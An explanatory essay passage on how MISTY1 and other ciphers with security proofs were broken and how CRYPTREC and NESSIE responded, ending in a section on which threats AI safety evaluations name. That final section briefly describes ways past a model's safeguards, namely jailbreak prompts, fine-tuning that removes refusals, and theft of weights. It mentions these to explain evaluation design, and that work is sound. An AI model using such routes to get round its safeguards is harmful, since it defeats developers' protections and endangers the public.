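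The amount of data has proved harder to reduce than the time. Bar-On's improvement cut the time by a factor of several hundred billion without reducing the data. Todo's version with 2^63.58 plaintexts still needed the least data when his journal article appeared in 2016. He wrote that a real reduction would require a more efficient characteristic, and left this as an open problem.

### Matsui's theorem stayed true

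Todo's attack does not contradict the proof. It uses no likely differential or good linear approximation, and the limit of 2^-56 on both still holds under the conditions Matsui stated. S7 spreads differences as evenly as any 7-bit table can, but products of two or three of its output bits have unusually low degree. These properties are separate, and the proof covers only the first.

Todo's characteristic holds for every choice of subkeys, so the attack also does not exploit the gap between the independent subkeys assumed in the proof and MISTY1's real ones. A version of MISTY1 with fully independent subkeys would meet the proof's assumption exactly and still have the six-round characteristic. The key schedule only affects how much work an attacker needs to recover the key using the characteristic.

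### Did protection against two attacks help against the third?

Integral attacks are easiest when the degree is low. Some nonlinearity helps against integral, differential and linear attacks, since a table with none would fail against all three. But Matsui wanted the S-boxes to have the best possible resistance to differential and linear cryptanalysis, and reaching that optimum limits the degree. *Degree of Composition of Highly Nonlinear Functions* (Canteaut and Videau, 2002) proved this thirteen years before Todo's attack.

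Almost bent functions have the best possible resistance to linear cryptanalysis, which guarantees the best possible resistance to differential cryptanalysis too. They exist only when the number of input bits is odd. S7 and S9 are both almost bent, which was possible because Matsui had split 16 bits into 9 and 7.

Almost bent functions such as S7 are extremely regular. Any XOR of S7's output bits agrees with any XOR of its input bits for exactly 56, 64 or 72 of the 128 inputs. The number of agreements minus the number of disagreements is therefore always −16, 0 or 16, so the linear probability is at most (16/128)^2 = 2^-6.

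The same regularity limits the degree. A formula in seven bits that includes the product of all seven equals 1 for an odd number of inputs, because that product equals 1 for only one input and every other product equals 1 for an even number. A formula that equals 1 for an even number of inputs therefore can't have degree 7. More of the high degrees are impossible if that number is a multiple of a larger power of 2 and so is the number of inputs for which the formula differs from each XOR of input bits.

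Multiplying output bits preserves most of this regularity. For two output bits f and g, ordinary arithmetic gives 2fg = f + g − (f ⊕ g). All three terms on the right belong to the regular family, so the product fg loses only one factor of 2. Canteaut and Videau's general result is that if all the differences between agreements and disagreements are divisible by 2^ℓ, a product of t output bits has degree at most

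n − ℓ + t

For an almost bent 7-bit table, n is 7 and ℓ is 4, so a product of t output bits has degree at most 3 + t. A product of two output bits therefore has degree at most 5, whatever the table's own degree. In any such table, part of the weakness that Todo used follows directly from Matsui's first criterion.

Canteaut and Videau also described an attack on whole ciphers that have five rounds and the same overall structure as DES and MISTY1. It works for nearly every almost bent round function. They traced a known attack on five rounds of MISTY1 without FL, a variant that Matsui's limit also covers, to the cipher's almost bent S-boxes.

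Todo's 2016 article notes that it is easy to choose a degree-3 table without the weakness, in which products of two or more output bits reach at least degree 6. Under Canteaut and Videau's limit, the product of two output bits in an almost bent table has degree at most 5, so Todo's alternative cannot be almost bent. Its linear probability must therefore be higher than 2^-6, and Matsui would have had to accept a weaker limit in his proof to use it.

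The loss might have been tolerable. If the best linear approximation in the replacement table held for 76 of the 128 inputs instead of 72, its linear probability would be 9/256, and Matsui's formulas would give a linear limit of about 2^-51 for the whole cipher. A linear attack that needs about 2^51 known plaintexts is still very demanding. But a designer who judges S-boxes first by their differential and linear probabilities would see only the worse number, because the proof doesn't cover the benefit.

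A compromise between S7 and Todo's alternative might exist. Canteaut and Videau's limit on the degree of a product of three output bits is 6, but S7 reaches only 5. An almost bent table of degree 3 whose triple products reached degree 6 would keep Matsui's optimal limits and turn a k of 6 into 3, whereas S7 turns it into 4 and Todo's alternative turns it into 2. Todo reports search results only for 4 and 2. There seems to be no published answer to whether such a table could have replaced S7 or would have stopped the six-round characteristic.

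Canteaut and Videau proposed a new design rule that the differences between agreements and disagreements should not all be divisible by a high power of 2. The AES S-box was the only highly nonlinear function they knew of that satisfied this rule. It works on 8 bits, the size Matsui had rejected for the sake of his proof.

Designers have a simple measure of resistance to differential attacks but still have none for integral attacks. Claude Carlet, a mathematician at the universities of Bergen and Paris 8, wrote in 2024 that researchers had studied functions with optimal resistance to differential attacks since the 1990s but had no corresponding notion of S-box resistance to integral attacks.

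## How do ciphers with security proofs come to be broken?

A cipher can be broken even though its security proof is correct, and published breaks show three ways this happens. Cryptographers may know about a kind of attack that the proof doesn't cover, but underestimate it. Someone may invent a new technique after the cipher is designed. Or an attack that the proof does cover may succeed because the attacker has something the proof assumes they lack, such as encryptions under two related keys. Researchers have attacked MISTY1 both with an underestimated method and with related keys.

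### Known attacks that went further than expected

Todo's attack lay outside the proof, but such attacks were already in print when Matsui designed MISTY1. In 1994 Xuejia Lai introduced higher-order differentials, the basis of the integral attacks that work by estimating algebraic degree. Knudsen's *Partial and Higher Order Differentials and Applications to the DES* (1995) used them against ciphers that were presumably secure against ordinary differential attacks. Matsui published his proofs in 1996 and the full design in 1997.

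In a notice of 16 July 2015, CRYPTREC, the Japanese government's project for evaluating ciphers, also described integral cryptanalysis as an already known attack, which Todo had made more efficient with a new technique. The notice is in *2015 年度 第１回暗号技術検討会* (2015), a set of meeting papers from Japan's economy ministry, METI.

The theory behind MISTY1 had already led to one broken cipher. Nyberg and Knudsen had designed a six-round prototype to show that their limits on differential probability could be reached in practice. Its round function cubes a 33-bit number in a finite field. Cubing spreads differences as evenly as possible, but it has an algebraic degree of only 2, so the cipher's degree at most doubles in each round.

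Jakobsen and Knudsen used this low degree to break the prototype in *The Interpolation Attack on Block Ciphers*. The attacker keeps the right half of the plaintext fixed, so the first round only XORs a constant into the left half. The degree in the bits that vary is then at most 2 after the second round, 4 after the third and 8 after the fourth. The fifth round copies one half of the block unchanged, so that half still has degree at most 8. If nine bits of the plaintext take all 512 combinations of values, the 512 resulting values of this half must XOR to zero.

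The attacker then guesses the 33-bit subkey of the sixth round, undoes that round for all 512 ciphertexts and checks the sum. This takes about 2^41 (two trillion) steps on average. Other cryptographers soon improved the attack and found all the round keys in 0.02 seconds on an ordinary workstation of the time.

Adding a few rounds would not have solved the problem. *Attacks on Block Ciphers of Low Algebraic Degree* (Jakobsen and Knudsen, 2001), the journal version of the 1997 paper, gives an attack on eight rounds that needs 2^17 chosen plaintexts and 2^82 steps. The 1997 paper also covers a simpler variant that cubes a 32-bit number directly and has the same kind of proof. This whole cipher can be written as a fairly short polynomial, which an attacker can reconstruct from enough plaintexts and their ciphertexts. Jakobsen and Knudsen estimated that this would work for up to 32 rounds, with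 about 2^32 chosen plaintexts and 2^63 steps.

Their 1997 paper appeared in the same conference volume as Matsui's design paper, so Matsui could hardly have taken account of it, but later evaluators of MISTY1 could have. Vaudenay wrote in *Decorrelation* (2003) that Nyberg and Knudsen's method had introduced algebraic properties that led to other attacks, and that Matsui had later used the same approach in practical ciphers.

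MISTY1 is much harder to attack than the prototype, so researchers attacked shortened versions. The table shows the main higher-order differential and integral attacks that Todo lists. An FL layer is a pair of FL functions, and the full cipher has five layers.

| Rounds | FL layers | Attack | Chosen plaintexts | Time in encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Higher-order differential | 1,408 | 2^17 |
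| 5 | 3 | Integral | 2^34 | 2^48 |
| 5 | 4 | Higher-order differential | 2^22 | 2^28 |
| 6 | 4 | Higher-order differential | 2^53.7 | 2^53.7 |
| 7 | 4 | Higher-order differential | 2^54.1 | 2^120.7 |
| 7 | 4 | Higher-order differential | 2^50.1 | 2^100.4 |
| 7 | 5 | Higher-order differential | 2^51.4 | 2^121 |
| 8 | 5 | Integral, with division property | 2^63.58 | 2^121 |

The best attack on five rounds with FL functions is practical. It needs about 34 megabytes of chosen plaintext, and Matsui's prototype chip could have done the equivalent encryption in under 40 seconds. Yet anyone who relied on the 2^-56 limit alone would have had no reason to prefer eight rounds to five.

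The first attack in the table dates from 1999, so researchers took 16 years to get from five rounds to eight. *Security Analysis of 7-Round MISTY1 against Higher Order Differential Attacks* (Tsunoo, Saito and colleagues, 2010) presented the first attack on seven rounds that worked for every key. It was only about 150 times faster than exhaustive search, but it left a margin of one round. Tsunoo and colleagues also replaced the key schedule, the part of the cipher that derives the subkeys, with a pseudorandom function. This did not make seven rounds substantially more resistant, which suggests that the simple key schedule was not the main problem.

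Kühn's *Cryptanalysis of Reduced-Round MISTY* uses impossible differentials, which are differences that can never occur at a given point in the cipher. If a guess at the last subkey produces one, the attacker knows the guess is wrong. A proof that no differential is very likely does not prevent this attack, which relies on a differential with probability zero. Any five rounds with MISTY1's overall structure and bijective round functions have such a differential, so the bijective functions that Matsui's proof requires also help the attacker.

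Kühn's results show that the FL functions were valuable. Without them, he could attack six rounds with 2^54 chosen plaintexts and 2^61 encryptions. With them, he proved that the general five-round pattern no longer works, and his attacks reached only four rounds. Others later used impossible differentials to attack six rounds with FL functions, but that attack takes 2^123.4 encryptions, compared with 2^53.7 for the higher-order differential attack on six rounds.

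By 2011, researchers at a Japanese government institute had identified the weakness that Todo would use. From 2006 to 2010, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) examined MISTY1 for attacks that exploit low degree, partly because the theory for proving security against them was immature. Tanaka wrote in *Security Evaluation of Cryptographic Technology* that the low degree of the S-boxes "causes a flaw in the security". The group found an attack on six rounds that needed about 490,000 chosen plaintexts, but it worked for only one key in about four billion.

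Tanaka concluded that the safety margin had shrunk from five rounds to two. The five-round figure came from subtracting the three rounds needed for the proof from the cipher's eight. But the proof does not cover attacks based on degree, so the margin against them had never been five. Tsunoo and colleagues had also already attacked seven rounds. Tanaka still judged MISTY1 secure enough for practical use, and Todo's attack does not contradict that judgement because it needs most of the codebook.

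Before the division property, evaluators could show that a known method of attack reached a certain number of rounds, but they had no reliable way to show that it could go no further. Todo (2016), in *Evolution of Symmetric-Key Cryptosystems*, points out that people regard a cipher as secure if nobody can attack it, so a cipher thought to be secure can suddenly be broken. The last step in breaking MISTY1 was a surprise, even though research was already heading in that direction.

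### COCONUT98 and the boomerang attack

COCONUT98 was broken by a technique its designer had not considered. Vaudenay published the cipher in 1998 to demonstrate decorrelation, his theory for proving resistance to certain attacks. It encrypts 64-bit blocks with a 256-bit key, passing the data through four ordinary rounds, a special module and four more ordinary rounds.

The module XORs the block with one secret 64-bit value and multiplies the result by another in a finite field. If two inputs differ by δ, the outputs differ by δ multiplied by the second secret value. Averaged over all keys, every nonzero output difference has the same probability, 1/(2^64 − 1). An attacker therefore cannot predict any difference across the module, and so cannot follow one through the whole cipher. Vaudenay used this to prove that the cipher has no good differentials.

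However, the user encrypts with one key at a time. For that key the multiplier is fixed, so every pair of inputs that differ by δ produces the same output difference. The attacker doesn't know this difference, but Wagner's *The Boomerang Attack* describes an attack that works without it.

Wagner's attack uses four texts instead of two. The attacker picks two plaintexts with a chosen difference and has them encrypted, then XORs a second chosen difference into both ciphertexts and has the results decrypted. If the attack works, the two new plaintexts have the same difference as the original two, which is why Wagner called it a boomerang. The unknown difference in the middle of the cipher occurs in two pairs, so it cancels out when the attacker combines them. The attacker therefore needs a likely differential for each half of the cipher, but not one for the whole.

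Each half of COCONUT98 has very likely differentials. The best path Wagner describes through four rounds has a probability of about 1/20. With a good choice of differences, about one in 1,900 sets of four texts behaves as the attacker wants, compared with about one in 2^64 for a random shuffle. Wagner estimated that an attacker could find the whole key with about 65,000 texts and as much work as 2^38 encryptions.

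To use the attack, the attacker must be able to choose both plaintexts and ciphertexts, and to choose later ones after seeing the results of earlier ones. Wagner notes that this is rarely possible in practice. He also mentions a version that needs only known plaintexts, but it takes 2^52 of them.

Designers had often argued that if no differential path through a cipher has a probability above p, any differential attack needs at least 1/p texts. Wagner called this a "folk theorem" and showed that it is false. It implied that a differential attack on COCONUT98 would need about 2^64 texts, but his attack used about 2^16. COCONUT98's security proof correctly limited the probability of differentials across the whole cipher, but such a limit does not rule out every attack that uses differences.

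Wagner estimated that without its decorrelation module, COCONUT98 could be broken by an ordinary differential attack with about 2^8 texts, so the module roughly squared the amount of data required. He suggested keeping decorrelation but strengthening the rounds on either side of the module, or putting a module in every round, as Vaudenay and colleagues had done in a later cipher, DFC.

The MISTY1 proof gives better protection against boomerang attacks, although Matsui published it three years before Wagner's paper. His limit of 2^-56 also applies to each four-round half of the cipher. If individual keys behave like the average, Wagner's formula gives a success probability of at most 2^-56 × 2^-56 = 2^-112, far below the probability for a random shuffle. A proof can therefore cover an attack that nobody has invented yet, if it limits the property that the attack depends on.

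How new a technique is depends partly on how broadly one defines an attack family. Wagner names several forerunners of the boomerang attack, including a 1994 combination of differential and linear cryptanalysis. He also describes the boomerang attack as an intermediate step between ordinary and higher-order differential attacks, because it uses the XOR of four related values. Todo's division property was likewise a new technique within an old family. However, there was more warning for MISTY1 than for COCONUT98. Researchers had been attacking MISTY1 with higher-order differentials for years, and anyone could see how many rounds they had reached. COCONUT98 was broken within about a year of publication by a method with no such record.

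### Familiar attacks with related keys

Matsui's proof does not cover related-key attacks. Differential cryptanalysis becomes much more powerful in these attacks because a difference in the keys can cancel a difference in the data.

KASUMI, a cipher for mobile phones, shows how large the effect can be. A group at the European standards body ETSI created it by modifying MISTY1, partly to make the hardware smaller. MISTY1 derives half of its expanded key by passing parts of the main key through the nonlinear function FI. KASUMI XORs those parts with fixed constants instead, so an attacker can easily predict how a change in the main key affects the subkeys.

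The designers considered related-key attacks and wrote in their evaluation report, "We expect that related key attacks do not work for this structure." They and outside evaluators found attacks on five of the eight rounds, and thought an attack on six might be possible, but not on all eight. *A related-key rectangle attack on the full KASUMI* (Biham, Dunkelman and Keller, 2005) then presented an attack on all eight rounds that was faster than exhaustive search, though it was far from practical because it took about 2^76 encryptions.

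Five years later, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir (2010), in *A Practical-Time Related-Key Attack on the KASUMI Cryptosystem*, reduced the time to about 2^32. Their program recovered a full 128-bit key in under two hours on one PC, using 2^26 texts and four related keys.

The attack builds on Wagner's boomerang attack. Flipping one particular key bit gives a differential that holds over three rounds with probability 1/4. The attack uses one such differential at the start and another near the end, with a single round between them. Each has to hold twice, which gives (1/4)^4, or 2^-8. The attack gets through the middle round with probability 2^-6, though a simple analysis would have predicted 2^-32. The combined probability for seven of the eight rounds is 2^-14.

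Dunkelman and colleagues found that the attack does not work on MISTY1. The attack depends on several coincidences that arose when ETSI's group changed the design, and a tiny further change to KASUMI's key schedule could reduce the probability for the middle round to zero. They did not claim that anyone could use the attack against phone calls, because mobile networks use KASUMI in a way that does not obviously give an attacker the related keys.

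Related-key attacks on MISTY1 itself followed. In 2013, two years before Todo, Jiqiang Lu and colleagues used one to attack all eight rounds. Their attack works only for certain weak keys, about one in 23 million, and requires 2^61 chosen ciphertexts and about 2^91 encryptions. Todo's was therefore the first attack on the full cipher that uses a single key and works for every possible key.

Taga, Ito and Okano (2024), in *Weak Keys of the Full MISTY1 Recovered in Practical Time*, found a much faster attack on a different, smaller set of weak keys. MISTY1 splits the main key into eight 16-bit words. Their attack uses two keys that differ in the same single bit of every word, but the key schedule derives the same additional key words from both.

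The attacker chooses two plaintexts whose difference cancels the difference between the keys just before the data enters each FI function. The S-boxes then receive identical inputs in both encryptions, so their strong resistance to differential cryptanalysis has no effect. Matsui's limit on the probability of any differential through FO is 2^-28 for a single key, but with these two related keys, one differential has a probability of 1.

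Only the FL functions still make the attack's outcome uncertain. Together they leave a 2^-9 probability of distinguishing MISTY1 from a random permutation, and a 2^-10 probability for the version of the attack that finds the key. Finding the key takes 256 chosen plaintexts and 32 megabytes of memory, and the search took less than two seconds on average on an ordinary desktop PC.

There are 3 × 2^74 of these weak keys. For a given choice of the bit that differs, nine bits of each 16-bit word are free, and the other seven together can take only two values. Across the key's eight words, this gives (2^9 × 2)^8 = 2^80 keys. The FL functions impose six further conditions, each halving the number, which leaves 2^74. Three choices of bit work equally well, which gives the factor of 3. S7's even spread of differences helps to keep the total low.

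Taga and colleagues do not consider the attack a realistic threat, for two reasons. Only about one key in six million billion is weak, so a randomly chosen key is almost certainly safe from this attack. The attacker also needs the owner to use a second key that is related to the first in exactly the right way.

However, they warn that related-key attacks can become realistic if a system generates or distributes its keys badly. This happened with TEA, a small cipher that the first Xbox games console used to check its software. A related-key weakness in TEA helped people get round the check. Whether a proof can safely exclude related keys therefore depends on the product that uses the cipher, and the cipher's designer may never see that product.

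Matsui's security proof for MISTY1 left out related-key attacks. KASUMI's designers named them in their evaluation and expected them to fail, but this did not protect KASUMI, because the evaluators tested those attacks less thoroughly than later researchers did.

### A cipher that has held up

AES is the most important counterexample. Its designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, had earlier worked with Knudsen on the cipher Square. They designed Square mainly to resist differential and linear cryptanalysis, as Matsui did with MISTY1. They first described the integral attack as an attack on Square, and they added rounds because of it before publishing the cipher.

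The designers of AES included this attack in their analysis. The best attacks they knew of on the version with a 128-bit key reached six rounds, so they specified ten. Their numerical argument against differential cryptanalysis limits the probability of any single path through four rounds to 2^-150, but they did not use that figure to decide that four rounds were enough.

AES remains secure in practice. In 2011 researchers published an attack on full AES with a 128-bit key that takes about 2^126 encryptions, a quarter of the work of exhaustive search. This counts as a break under Schneier's strict rule, but it makes no difference to users. Taga and colleagues note that researchers have also attacked the two versions with longer keys faster than exhaustive search, when the attacker has encryptions under related keys.

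Knowing about the integral attack probably helped Daemen and Rijmen, but it can't explain the whole difference between AES and MISTY1. AES encrypts 128-bit blocks instead of 64-bit ones, and its S-box has degree 7, while MISTY1's have degrees 2 and 3. A higher degree makes integral attacks harder whether or not the designer chose it for that reason.

Matsui's next major design was Camellia, a cipher with 128-bit blocks that he published in 2000 with colleagues from Mitsubishi Electric and NTT. They calculated its resistance to differential and linear cryptanalysis, as before, but also designed it to withstand higher-order differential attacks.

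These cases don't show how often ciphers with security proofs get broken. MISTY1, COCONUT98, KASUMI and the Nyberg-Knudsen prototype appear here because attacks on them succeeded, and AES because it is famous for having survived. Estimating a failure rate would require a list of every cipher published with such a proof and a measure of how hard people had tried to break each one. Many ciphers get little attention after publication, and some that look secure may never have faced a serious attack.

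## What did the certifying bodies say before and after the break?

Two public projects, CRYPTREC in Japan and NESSIE in Europe, examined MISTY1 alongside competing ciphers between 2000 and 2003, and both recommended it in February 2003. Their evaluators went well beyond the two attacks in Matsui's proof and also tested the cipher against the family of attacks that Todo later used. They missed the break because nobody yet knew how to extend such attacks to all eight rounds.

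### CRYPTREC: "practically secure"

CRYPTREC began in 2000, when the Japanese government wanted to know which ciphers it could safely use in its online services. According to Kurokawa, CRYPTREC invited submissions, evaluated them over three fiscal years and published its list of recommended ciphers in February 2003. The government decided that ministries buying information systems should use the listed ciphers wherever possible, according to CRYPTREC (2018).

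A subcommittee of 14 specialists evaluated the ciphers that use a shared secret key. Its chair, Toshinobu Kaneko, had helped develop higher-order differential attacks on versions of MISTY1 without the FL functions. According to Kaneko (2003), *Report on Evaluation of Symmetric-Key Cryptographic Techniques*, the subcommittee examined block ciphers for resistance to differential, linear and higher-order differential attacks. Kaneko grouped the higher-order attacks with the attack on Square that gave rise to integral cryptanalysis. The subcommittee also checked how quickly a small change in the input spreads through the output, and tried several more specialised methods, including impossible differentials.

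CRYPTREC's 2003 verdict on MISTY1 was "practically secure". Kaneko used the same phrase for all nine block ciphers on the list, including Triple DES (DES applied three times with different keys), though he also reported that Triple DES "can be theoretically broken". "Practically secure" therefore meant that nobody could realistically carry out a known attack, even if the cipher counted as broken under Schneier's strict rule. Todo's attack doesn't contradict that verdict, although it would have contradicted a claim that no attack was faster than exhaustive search.

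Kaneko also compared each cipher's number of rounds with the number that researchers could attack. MISTY1 has eight rounds, and the best attack, a higher-order differential one, reached five. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, and the best attack reached seven. Both ciphers had three rounds to spare. Twelve years later, the best attack on full MISTY1 was vastly faster than exhaustive search, while the best single-key attack on full AES was only slightly faster. At least for these two ciphers, the number of spare rounds was a poor guide to how well they would resist later attacks.

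The subcommittee that judged the ciphers included employees of Mitsubishi Electric, NEC, Toshiba, NTT, Fujitsu and Hitachi, all of which had ciphers on the recommended list. The Mitsubishi member, Toshio Tokita, had written about MISTY with Matsui. NEC's member, Yukiyasu Tsunoo, later led the attack on seven rounds. The companies employed many of the people qualified to do the work, but they also had a commercial interest in the result. In 2002 Mitsubishi Electric wrote in its technical magazine that CRYPTREC had found no problems "at present" with eight-round MISTY1, and that many government systems already used MISTY.

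### NESSIE: "no serious security flaws"

NESSIE was a research project funded by the European Union and run by six universities and Siemens. According to *Final report of European project number IST-1999-12324* (Preneel, Biryukov and colleagues, 2004), two partners independently assessed each submission and then wrote a joint summary. The project dropped some candidates at that stage, analysed the others further and discussed the results at open workshops. It had a separate category for ciphers with 64-bit blocks, because mobile networks were expected to use them for another 10 to 15 years. MISTY1 was the only such cipher among the 17 algorithms in the final selection.

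The team was extremely well qualified. Lars Knudsen had helped develop both the theory behind Matsui's proof and integral cryptanalysis. Eli Biham and Orr Dunkelman would publish an attack on full KASUMI two years later. Preneel, Biryukov and colleagues (2003), in *NESSIE security report*, reviewed at least six kinds of analysis besides ordinary differential and linear cryptanalysis:

| Analysis | Finding for MISTY1 |
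|---|---|
| Higher-order differential | Attacks on five rounds without FL |
| Integral | Attack on five rounds with FL |
| Slicing, which uses the structure of the FL functions | Attack on four rounds with FL |
| Slide, which uses repeated subkeys | Works without FL for 65,536 of the 2^128 keys |
| Impossible differentials | Cover five rounds without FL; FL appears to prevent them |
| Algebraic, which describes the cipher as a system of equations | 4,080 equations in 3,856 variables, but no attack |

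A summary table in the security report lists the integral attack as reaching six rounds, but the main text gives five, which matches Todo's later survey.

Preneel and colleagues concluded that researchers had studied MISTY1 widely for five years and found "no serious security flaws". They called its provable security its main advantage. They also listed the low algebraic degree of its S-boxes as a potential weakness and noted that it had already led to higher-order differential attacks. Anyone considering MISTY1 in 2003 could therefore have read about the general weakness that Todo exploited twelve years later.

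The evaluators saw less reason to worry about it because they thought the FL functions could significantly change the cipher's algebraic degree. But, like Matsui, they gave no figure for this protection.

One of NESSIE's comparisons shows how a measure can miss a weakness. A cipher should be harder to attack algebraically if the equations describing it contain many more terms than there are equations. By this count MISTY1, with a surplus of 9,464 terms, looked better than its rival Khazad, with 4,400. Preneel and colleagues warned that this could be misleading. MISTY1 scored well partly because the count used only equations of degree 2, while S7, one of its S-boxes, has a much shorter description in equations of degree 3.

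The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body IEC also included MISTY1 in the 2010 edition of their block cipher standard, ISO/IEC 18033-3. This probably adds little independent evidence of security, because the standard specifies ciphers without reporting new tests of them, and NESSIE had always intended standards bodies to adopt its results.

### The move to the candidate list

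In March 2013 CRYPTREC replaced its single list with three. The "recommended" list was for secure ciphers that were already widely used or likely to become so. The "candidate" list was for ciphers that CRYPTREC considered secure but that had not shown enough use. The "monitored" list was for ciphers that it no longer recommended but still allowed for compatibility with older systems. MISTY1 went from the old recommended list to the candidate list.

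METI explains that CRYPTREC took market conditions and actual use into account when it made the move, because the world was settling on a few standard ciphers. The move was not a warning about security. By contrast, CRYPTREC put the cipher RC4 on the monitored list after evaluators found that attacks on it could be practical in some situations.

After 2003, the attack by Tsunoo and colleagues cut MISTY1's safety margin from three rounds to one. A buyer could not have learned this from MISTY1's new position on the 2013 list, which it shared with ciphers that merely had too few users.

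### The notices of 2015

On 16 July 2015, a month before Todo presented his attack at Crypto 2015, CRYPTREC's evaluation committee published a notice about it in Japanese and English. The committee accepted that the attack was the first to find the key of full MISTY1 faster than exhaustive search. It judged the attack unlikely to lead to a realistic threat, because an attacker would need almost all of the 2^64 possible pairs of plaintext and ciphertext and an enormous amount of computation.

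The second reason held for two weeks, until Bar-On published his much faster attack on 30 July. On 12 August the committee issued a second notice, which now described the computing time, 2^69.5 encryptions, as realistic. The committee still saw no realistic threat, but only because of the amount of data the attack needed.

Todo's view of the practical risk was the same. But the notices show how quickly an argument based on the data and time needed for the best known attack can weaken. If someone had reduced the data as sharply as Bar-On reduced the time, the committee would have had no argument left.

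Again, some of the people judging the attack had links to the cipher. According to METI's papers, Matsui sat on the advisory board above the committee in March 2015. The committee's 13 members included Kaneko but nobody from Mitsubishi Electric. Todo agreed with the verdict, so there is no need to suspect that these links affected it.

### How CRYPTREC handles new attacks

The notices were part of a permanent process. CRYPTREC's staff follow conferences, journals and online material, analyse anything that affects a listed cipher, and report it to the evaluation committee. If there seems to be a problem, the committee discusses the evidence and decides how to respond.

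In the fiscal year of the MISTY1 break, CRYPTREC also approved a procedure for publishing news about weaknesses. The committee first asks whether an attack succeeds against the cipher as specified, or at least makes attacks on it much cheaper. It then puts the news in one of four categories:

| Category | Purpose | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A | Emergency response to a complete failure of the cipher | Rapid notice and a published security evaluation |
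| B | Preventing overreaction by giving accurate information | Rapid notice and a published security evaluation |
| C | Encouraging long-term precautions | Announcement or evaluation if needed |
| D | No action needed | None |

The MISTY1 notices would fit category B, which is useful because the word "broken" can suggest an emergency. But a body that tries to prevent overreaction could also play down a problem. The promise of a published evaluation helps guard against this, because outsiders can check the evaluation. CRYPTREC's rapid notices, by contrast, rely on information that others have already published.

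CRYPTREC removes a cipher from its recommended list if it finds a security problem under real operating conditions. It does not let designers keep a cipher on the list by changing its specification, so a version of MISTY1 with a different S7 would have to qualify as a new cipher. CRYPTREC also warns that its findings may not hold in the future, which is not clear from the words "practically secure" alone.

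### A limit on data instead of a warning

CRYPTREC spent more than two years considering what to do about MISTY1. In the end, it adopted a rule prompted by a different attack.

In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent presented Sweet32, an attack on internet connections that encrypt large amounts of data with a 64-bit block cipher. A common way to encrypt long messages is to XOR each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. If two ciphertext blocks are identical, the inputs to the cipher were identical too, so an eavesdropper can work out the XOR of the two plaintext blocks. An eavesdropper who already knows one of those blocks can then work out the other.

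The chance of such a match depends on the block size. For q blocks of 64 bits, the expected number of matching pairs is about q^2 / 2^65. With 2^32 blocks, or 32 GiB, there is about a 40% chance of at least one match. A better S-box or more rounds would not lower this chance, because even a perfectly random shuffle of 64-bit blocks would produce matches at this rate.

In November 2017 the US standards agency NIST lowered its recommended limit on data encrypted with one Triple DES key from 2^32 blocks to 2^20. At that limit, the chance that two encrypted blocks match is about one in 34 million. CRYPTREC applied the same limit to every 64-bit block cipher on its lists, but allowed 2^21 blocks for a common method of authenticating messages. Its advisory board approved the change on 29 March 2018. CRYPTREC decided that MISTY1 needed no warning of its own, because anyone who followed the general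 rule would also be safe from the attacks on the full cipher published since 2015.

The data requirements of Todo's and Bar-On's attacks support this. A block is eight bytes, so the limit of 2^20 blocks is 8 MiB and the full codebook is 128 EiB. The version of Todo's attack that uses the least data needs about 96 EiB under one key, some 13 trillion times the limit. Even if the attack needed a billion times less data, it would still exceed the limit by a factor of more than 10,000.

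Before 2018, CRYPTREC's list had only advised users to choose a cipher with 128-bit blocks if they could. The new rule gave those who still used MISTY1 a precise limit, but at the speed of Matsui's prototype chip, a user would reach it in about 0.15 seconds, and encrypting a 1 GiB file would take 128 keys. CRYPTREC acknowledged that the rule would also restrict uses other than encrypted communication, but wanted to stay consistent with international standards.

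A data limit can stop an undiscovered attack if the attack needs more data than the limit allows. The table applies CRYPTREC's limit to attacks described earlier.

| Attack | Blocks needed in total | Possible within 2^20 blocks per key? |
|---|---|---|
| Todo, full MISTY1 | 2^63.58 | No |
| Lu and colleagues, MISTY1 with weak, related keys | 2^61 | No |
| Dunkelman and colleagues, KASUMI with four related keys | 2^26 | No |
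| Taga and colleagues, MISTY1 with weak, related keys | 256 | Yes |

The last attack needs only 2 KiB of chosen plaintext. A limit low enough to prevent it would make the cipher almost useless, so users have to rely on generating their keys randomly and independently.

At the March 2018 meeting the advisory board also moved Triple DES from the recommended list to the monitored list because NIST was phasing it out. The evaluation committee had proposed that the three 64-bit ciphers on the candidate list, including MISTY1, stay there until it had studied them further. So MISTY1 was still on the candidate list nearly three years after Todo broke it.

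## Which threats do AI safety evaluations name?

MISTY1's evaluators could work from a list of attack methods because cryptographers already agreed that the harm was an attacker learning the key or the plaintext. AI models could cause many kinds of harm, so their evaluators must first choose which to test for. Companies, governments and an industry consortium have published lists for this purpose. The European Union's list goes furthest in telling developers to look for serious risks that it doesn't name.

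### Harms, capabilities and methods

A list of harms names bad outcomes, such as a chemical attack that kills many people. A list of capabilities names things a model can do that might lead to such outcomes, such as finding flaws in software. A list of attack methods names ways to get past a model's safeguards, such as a type of malicious prompt.

Many documents mix the three. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names large cyberattacks as a harm and hacking ability as a possible source of it. It also says that safeguards should withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning. Jailbreaking means using prompts to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Fine-tuning is further training, which can remove the refusals altogether.

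Suppose a developer wants to show that its model won't help an amateur make a chemical weapon. Testers ask the public version thousands of questions about such weapons, and it refuses every time. The test covers this harm but not every way of causing it. Someone might find a jailbreak that the testers didn't try, or steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run a copy without the safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic therefore asks developers to argue that neither ordinary use of their products nor theft of the weights will make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

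Testing capability avoids part of this problem. If a model cannot give useful help even without safeguards, a jailbreak that removes them will not get useful help from it either. Similarly, Matsui's limit gave some protection against the boomerang attack because it restricted a property that the attack needs. But testers can miss some of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a single round of capability testing as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling".

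Capability tests also stop being reassuring once models become capable. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra. A developer that cannot argue that its model is too weak to do harm has to rely more on safeguards, so the method of attack matters again.

### The companies' lists

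METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies for severe risks from their most advanced models. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates such models. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind show how much the lists of threats can differ.

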